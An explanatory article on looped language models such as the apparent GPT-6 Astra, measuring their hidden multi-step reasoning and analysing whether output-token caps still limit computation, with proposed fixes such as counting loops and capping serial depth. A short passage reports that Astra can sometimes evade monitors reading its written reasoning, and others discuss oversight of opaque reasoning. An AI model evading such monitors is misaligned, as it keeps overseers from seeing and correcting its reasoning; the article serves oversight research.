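Subramani tested contamination directly by writing 24 new questions and putting each to Astra and Sol at least 20 times. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples per model. Most questions required a chain of facts. One asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Longer versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description that the model had to work out first.

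| How the question identified the city | Astra (% correct) | Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal, with few samples, no error bars and questions chosen by one person, and a model can sometimes guess the end of a chain without working through it. But the questions were written after Astra was trained, so contamination can't explain these results. The results also show how uneven the ability is, because a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in about two minutes.

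### Capability or architecture

OpenAI attributes the change to better models. Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay from 6 September, gave three reasons why the company can rely less on written reasoning:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line around the reasoning that it deliberately leaves unsupervised.
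- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The list does not include looping. Korbak likewise blamed a jump in intelligence and ruled out both architecture changes and direct training pressure on the written reasoning. His evidence is about controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning may contain. The UK institute found that Astra obeyed such a constraint in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent. According to Korbak, controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike with earlier models, and over several generations it has tracked how capable models are without written reasoning.

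OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though not on problems that it needs long written reasoning to solve.

Based on Astra's general ability, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would have expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, and he thinks something else must account for the rest. He notes that OpenAI's research in March had found that reinforcement learning lowers controllability, whereas Astra's rose. The possible causes he lists include looping, accidental pressure on the written reasoning during training, and training text that now contains many examples of laboratories reading their models' thoughts. He adds that OpenAI should hope it is wrong about capability being the cause, since a company can reverse a change in architecture but can't stop models from growing more capable without giving up progress.

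Subramani's more basic objection is that "more intelligent" does not explain how a model gets through more steps before its first token. Some mechanism has to retrieve more facts and combine them, and looping is a natural candidate. In an ordinary network, a fact stored in layer 20 can't be used if the query for it isn't computed until layer 40. A loop sends the state back through the same layers, so the model can look the fact up on the next pass.

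The size of the jump does not rule out looping, even within Pachocki's limit. *Think Fast* estimates from open models that the time horizon doubles when the number of layers rises by a factor of 1.3. A model twice as deep would then have a horizon about six times as long, which would raise Sol's 3.6 minutes to 22. The paper gives the exact number with low confidence, because the deeper models in its data also differed in other ways. Repeated layers probably add less than new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra is deeper than Sol. Still, if ability rises that steeply with depth, staying "within a factor of two" would allow a large gain.

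Korbak's evidence does not rule out looping either. Astra's architecture presumably stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, so it can't by itself have caused a rise during that stage. But reinforcement learning could have taught the model to make better use of loops it already had. Contamination, a larger model and better pretraining data could also each explain part of the jump in mathematics.

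OpenAI could settle much of this by running Astra with fewer loops on the same questions, if its design allows that. Looped models such as Ouro can produce a prediction after every loop, so this kind of test shows how much the later loops contribute. If Astra kept its lead on Subramani's questions with a single loop, Pachocki's explanation would be much stronger. For now, the evidence supports a real and large increase in what Astra can do silently, with looping as a plausible partial cause.

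### Time, tokens and cost per task

The efficiency figures in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, measure time. In the company's simulation of response times on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra completed 72.6 percent of tasks at about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes each for Sol. On Mind2Web, a test of using websites, tasks finished 1.9 times as fast, but that speedup reflects both the new model and an update to Codex, the software through which it operates the computer. Both results are OpenAI's own, and neither includes the tokens or price per task.

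Even exact token counts would not show how much computation Astra saves. Suppose a model with 100 layers runs half of them twice. Each token then passes through 150 layers and takes about 1.5 times as many operations. If the extra depth lets the model finish a task in 667 tokens instead of 1,000, the token count falls by a third, but the total number of operations stays about the same, as does the longest serial chain, at about 100,000 layers. A customer charged a fixed price per token would pay a third less for the same amount of computation.

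Kahn describes looping as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. That is true only if the looped model writes few enough tokens to offset the extra computation each token takes.

Other changes could reduce Astra's token counts without any loop. The UK institute found that Astra writes its reasoning in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5, and a compressed style uses fewer tokens whatever the architecture. A larger model also tends to need fewer written steps. Raschka compares the possible effect of looping with the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data. An evaluator would need two versions of Astra that differ only in loop count to isolate the loop's effect, and OpenAI has released only one.

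## Whether output-token caps still work when depth per token can change

OpenAI's developer page for Astra lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, five reasoning levels and a price of $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's loop count, so customers can't work out from these figures how much computation each token takes.

That doesn't matter much to a customer who only wants to control a bill. It matters to an evaluator or regulator who wants a cap to limit what the model can do. The argument that such caps have become meaningless goes like this:

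1. An output-token cap limits only the tokens that a model writes.
2. An operator can raise the computation behind each token at run time.
3. Extra computation makes the model more capable.
4. Therefore the cap does not limit what the model can do.

Statements 1 to 3 support the weaker conclusion that a model may do more under a cap than its token count suggests. The cap would limit nothing only if computation per token could rise without limit and capability kept rising with it. Whether that can happen depends on how the model sets its loop count.

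### Fixed, adjustable and unlimited loop counts

If the loop count is fixed, the operator can't raise the computation per token, so the argument fails at its second step. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, calculate that a model that runs m of its N layers a second time needs (N + m) / N times as much computation per token. A 36-layer model that repeats nine layers needs 45/36 = 1.25 times as much.

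But anyone who holds a model's weights can add a loop to it. Sukthanker and Cameron did this to Qwen3-8B, repeating nine of its 36 layers without any training. Its score rose from 89.4 to 91.4 on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant. So the developer of an open model can't guarantee a fixed depth per token, though a loop added without training seems to help little.

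If the loop count is adjustable but has a known maximum, the second step holds up to that maximum. The cap still limits computation to the number of tokens multiplied by the computation per token at the highest setting. Whether the extra computation helps depends on the model's training. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures this using fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B that loop the entire network, with a small added component that stops looping on a token when it predicts that another loop would not help. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, with every model limited to 32,000 output tokens per answer.

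| Maximum loops | Computation per token, relative to no loop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loop) | 1.00 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 40.6 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 40.9 |
| 8 | 2.37 | 42.5 |

Models under the same token limit therefore scored up to 4.8 points apart. The team trained a separate model for each row, so these results don't show how much one model gains when an operator turns up a setting. They also tested a version built like Ouro that ran four loops on every token. It used 3.75 times as much computation per token as the model without a loop but scored slightly lower, at 36.4, so extra computation raises capability only if the model has learned to use it.

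The argument is strongest when the halting rule has no maximum. *LT2* (2026) notes that under such a rule, the same token can stop at different points in different texts. A difficult prompt would then raise the computation per token without anyone changing a setting, and a token cap would not limit total computation. The third step is still doubtful, because loops that run after the state has settled change nothing, and loops beyond the trained range have usually made answers worse.

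This case is hypothetical for now. Ouro, Park and colleagues' converted models, and You and colleagues' models all have a maximum depth per token. LT2's developers used a fixed depth in pretraining.

### Counting every position and every loop

The formula for a looped model's work per token, summed over positions, covers all of these designs, along with pause tokens and latent steps:

work ≈ 2 × Σᵢ (F + rᵢ × S)

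The sum covers every position i at which the network computes, including prompt tokens, pauses, latent steps and written tokens, whether or not the provider counts them. F and S are again the parameters outside and inside the shared block, and rᵢ is the loop count at position i. In an ordinary model every rᵢ is 1. Some models, such as those of You and colleagues, make a prediction after each loop to decide whether to stop. For these models, S also includes the output layer's parameters. The formula leaves out attention over earlier text.

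An output-token cap limits how many terms in the sum come from written tokens, but not the other terms or the size of any rᵢ.

A similar sum gives the longest serial chain, counted in layers:

serial depth ≈ Σⱼ (f + rⱼ × s)

Here f is the number of layers outside the loop and s is the number inside it. The sum includes only written tokens and latent steps, the positions whose results go back to the bottom of the network for the next position. The prompt, including any pauses in it, adds at most one pass.

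Researchers already use parts of this accounting. Sukthanker and Cameron multiply the number of prompt and generated tokens by the operations per token. You et al. add up the loops run for each generated token. In *Dynamic K-Head*, Li, Chen et al. (2026) count latent steps, the special tokens around them and all text, but weight every position equally.

A hypothetical model shaped like Huginn has 2 billion parameters and four layers outside its loop, and 1.5 billion parameters and four layers inside it. It reads a 500-token prompt and writes 1,000 tokens, the most its cap allows.

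| Setting | Output tokens counted | Positions computed | Operations | Serial depth (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loop | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10.5 trillion | 8,000 |
| 4 loops | 1,000 | 1,500 | 24 trillion | 20,000 |
| 32 loops | 1,000 | 1,500 | 150 trillion | 132,000 |
| 32 loops, plus 10 uncounted pauses per written token | 1,000 | 11,500 | 1,150 trillion | 132,000 |
| 32 loops, plus 10 uncounted latent steps per written token | 1,000 | 11,500 | 1,150 trillion | 1,452,000 |

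The provider would report 1,000 output tokens in every row, while the number of operations varies about 110-fold and the depth about 180-fold. Attention over earlier text would add roughly 16 percent to the operations in the last two rows. These figures measure computation, so the model in the last row would not necessarily be 100 times as capable as the one in the first.

Lowering the output cap would not bring the work back to its one-loop level. At 32 loops, reading the prompt alone takes 50 trillion operations, nearly five times what the whole task took at one loop.

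The next table shows what each mechanism adds. One pass means one full run of the network at one position.

| Change | Counted output tokens | Work | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write n more tokens | n | n passes | n passes |
| Run the shared block r times instead of once | 0 | up to r times as much | up to r times as much |
| Let a halting rule choose the loop count | 0 | varies with the text | varies with the text |
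| Put n pauses in the prompt | 0 | n passes | 0 |
| Have the model write n pauses | n | n passes | 0, unless loops share cache entries |
| Take n latent steps in sequence | 0 to n, as the provider decides | n passes | n passes |
| Refine a block of n latent positions R times | as the provider decides | n × R passes | R passes |

### What a cap limits at any depth

An output-token cap still limits how much a model can deliver, however long it computes on each token. Each Huginn token carries at most 16 bits, so a 1,000-token cap limits the output to 2,000 bytes of information, or about 750 words of text. A cap of that size rules out a program of several thousand lines, a long proof or a detailed manual if it applies to the whole task. If it applies to each response, a user can ask for the rest in the next one.

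A cap also limits how many actions an agent can take, because the model has to write each command as tokens. If a command takes 50 tokens, a 1,000-token cap allows at most 20 commands. Extra loops can help the model choose better commands, but they can't replace the information that commands return. For example, a model that doesn't know which software a server runs has to send a request to find out.

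A short command can get around both limits by starting a large program, downloading one, or handing the task to another model whose tokens the cap doesn't count. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a budget that does count those tokens, because it covers the prompt and output tokens of every call in a task. Before each call, the system reserves tokens for the maximum output and refuses the call if the total would exceed the budget.

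An output-token cap does very little to limit tasks with short answers once the reasoning is hidden. A chess move, a password or the result of a calculation takes only a few tokens, so before models looped, the cap mattered mainly because the written reasoning counted toward it.

Moving reasoning out of the text leaves more of the cap for the answer, even when the answer is long. Suppose a model with a 1,000-token cap writes 800 tokens of reasoning and 200 of code. If extra loops cut the written reasoning to 200 tokens, the model can write 800 tokens of code under the same cap.

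An output-token cap that severely restricts one model may hardly affect another that reasons more briefly. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under token budgets from 1,000 to 256,000. With the largest budget, average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. Accuracy fell substantially as the budget shrank, but least for the models that had used the fewest tokens. A model that does more of its reasoning in loops would probably resemble these concise models.

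### Repairing the cap

A provider could **count token-loops**, counting each token against the cap once for every loop it receives. This would overcount computation in Huginn, where 32 loops take only 14 times as much computation as one, so the provider should instead weight each token by the number of operations it takes. *Thinking Costs Tokens* similarly weights tokens by price, counting an input token as 0.17 of an output token because GPT-5.4 mini's input price is about a sixth of its output price.

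This fix would cover both a raised loop count and a halting rule without a maximum, because the count grows as the model runs. It would miss hidden positions unless the provider counted those too. It would also treat one 32-loop token as equal to 14 written tokens, although people can read only the written tokens.

Only the provider could report the number of operations. According to *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026), customers get exact token counts from the provider's usage data but can't observe operations or cache use.

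**Counting hidden positions** would cover latent steps and any pauses the provider inserts, but the count has to include text as well. In one example from Li, Chen and colleagues, their model took a single latent step and then wrote 28 tokens, including three lines of calculation. With two special tokens, the total was 31, while counting only latent steps would have given 1.

A cap on token positions would not count loops, and it would count pauses in the prompt only if it included input. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, used budgets that include input, output and reasoning tokens, so they would count such pauses.

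The provider would again have to supply the count, and outsiders may not trust it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared systems by requested reasoning budget because it judged the API's reported thinking-token counts unreliable.

A developer could also **fix and publish a maximum loop count**. A halting rule could still vary the number of loops, but only up to that maximum, so an outsider could use the formula to calculate an upper limit on computation. The maximum means little unless the developer also publishes the size of the looped block, because running a 100-layer network 32 times involves far more hidden computation than running four layers 32 times.

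The limit may also be higher than the computation a model actually uses. In You et al., a model with a maximum of eight loops used only 2.37 times as much computation per token as the model without a loop. A regulator who assumed eight loops for every token would overestimate its computation more than threefold.

The developer would report the maximum and enforce it in its serving software. For open models, the published figure would describe only how the developer intends people to run them.

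**Testing at the maximum setting before choosing the cap** comes closest to measuring capability itself. An evaluator would run the model at its highest loop count under several token caps, then choose a cap at which the model could not do what the evaluator wants to prevent. This covers any mechanism the test configuration includes, even one the evaluator doesn't know about.

But the highest setting does not always give the best results. Li, Chen and colleagues ran a latent-reasoning model with between 0 and 12 steps on 1,319 GSM8K problems. With the six steps used in training, it solved 690. It solved 138 of the other 629 with fewer steps and only 30 with more, counting 13 problems in both groups. Ouro also did worse with eight loops than with four. An evaluator should therefore test the whole range of settings and use the best result.

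The token budget has to vary too. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million. Scores rose by 11.7 points on average, though the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger budget raised scores by 0.3 points.

They recommend reporting capability as a function of the computation available and comparing models at matched budgets. Their budgets are in tokens, so for looped models an evaluator would need to convert the budgets to operations or add loop count as a second dimension. The provider would have to let the evaluator control the loop setting. No test would cover later fine-tuning that teaches the model to use more loops.

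**Resetting the cap when the architecture changes** would prevent a provider from applying a limit chosen for an ordinary model to its looped successor. Redwood Research's disclosure proposal has a similar trigger, suggesting that outside experts review the evidence on monitoring whenever a new architecture or training method produces a capable model with much greater serial depth.

An operator can raise the loop count or move a halting rule's threshold without a new architecture. So a reset rule would need to cover those settings and further training, and the developer would have to announce each change.

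The last fix is to **cap serial depth as well as work**. A limit on work alone lets a model replace readable steps with hidden ones. With 150 trillion operations, the Huginn-shaped model can process 1,500 positions at 32 loops or about 21,000 positions at one loop. If the positions in the second case were written tokens, they would leave a long text to inspect. A cap on opaque serial depth would allow the second case and could forbid the first. It would also restrict latent chains. The limit on work would cover pauses and wide latent blocks, which add almost no depth.

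A model could use the same depth more effectively, or write reasoning that people can no longer follow, without exceeding either limit. Redwood Research considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure to track, but says the rough distribution of depths and the greatest depth at which the model still performs well would also be useful. Developers would calculate all three, and outside evaluators would have to verify them.

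The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer, other things being equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long serial problems, until interpretability methods offer comparable insight. A developer who followed this advice would have less need to cap depth, because the architecture would limit it.

### Whether cost keeps loop counts low

Many people who work on looped models would reply that nobody is going to run hundreds of loops, because loops take computation that the operator could use for something else. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives this tradeoff as the reason developers don't loop a million times. With a fixed amount of computation, deeper tokens mean fewer tokens, so there is a best balance between the two. The essay guesses that OpenAI found this balance at two to four times the usual depth. A reader of *On Recent Results in LLM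 Latent Reasoning* raised a related objection, that a developer with enough computation to loop a model could build a bigger one instead.

Sukthanker and Cameron provide the best experimental support for this reply. They looped Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters by repeating about a quarter of the layers once. They compared each looped model with the same model trained identically without the loop, and with the most accurate unlooped option that used no more computation.

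Only the smallest looped model beat both rivals. After a short round of fine-tuning, it scored 48.3 percent on two maths benchmarks, compared with 44.2 without the loop. After the same fine-tuning, the larger looped models scored slightly lower, with 82.3 against 82.7 at 4 billion parameters and 85.9 against 86.5 at 9 billion, but these differences were not significant.

The tests were hard enough to show a gain, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 points higher than the 4-billion one across five benchmarks. From that gap, Sukthanker and Cameron estimated that a loop worth its extra computation should add about 2.5 points at 4 billion parameters. The measured gain was zero, plus or minus about 1.1 points.

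Part of the gain at 0.8 billion parameters came from helping the model finish its answers. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Budget forcing, which ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit to make the model answer, raised the unlooped model from 44 to 54 percent. When both models used budget forcing and had three times as much fine-tuning, the looped model was still ahead by about four points. Under a tight cap, a better way of ending the reasoning can therefore help more than extra depth.

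Looping also made each token take 1.2 to 1.3 times as long on one H100 processor. An unlooped 4-billion-parameter model scored 83 percent and took only 1.4 times as long per token as the small one. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore recommend looping only when the number of parameters can't grow, as on a phone.

You and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different method. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without a loop levelled off at 12.0 percent on competition maths, using about 192 trillion operations per answer. Their looped model scored 15.4 percent with the same computation. Over nine mostly harder benchmarks, the average gain was 3.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 at 8 billion. These results come from the method's own designers, and the scores for the smallest model are low.

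The two studies agree more than they seem to. You and colleagues also found that fixed loops added after pretraining did worse than no loop at equal computation. They got their gain by training the model and its halting rule together, using 3.4 billion tokens for the smallest model. Sukthanker and Cameron's fine-tuned loops were trained on at most half a billion tokens and ran at a fixed depth. Diminishing returns therefore depend on the training method, which developers are improving.

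Latency also limits hidden computation, but that limit may weaken. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) observes that an ordinary looped model has no inherent advantage over rivals given the same response time, because its loops must run in sequence. The paper's own design, like LoopCoder-v2, runs loops in parallel for neighbouring tokens. The model by You and colleagues with a two-loop maximum needed 22 percent more operations per token than the model without a loop and took 30 to 34 percent longer to answer, a delay most users would tolerate.

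At Astra's price, 1,000 output tokens cost 5 cents. If a provider raised the loop count enough to multiply the computation by 14, as happens in Huginn between 1 and 32 loops, and passed on the full increase, the same 1,000 tokens would cost about 70 cents. That would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but trivial for someone trying to solve one valuable problem.

An output-token cap that doesn't also limit computation gives operators and developers a reason to use mechanisms it doesn't count. Without a cap, an operator often finds an extra written token a better use of computation than an extra loop. Under a strict cap the extra token isn't available, so the only ways to use more computation on the task are loops, pauses in the prompt and latent steps.
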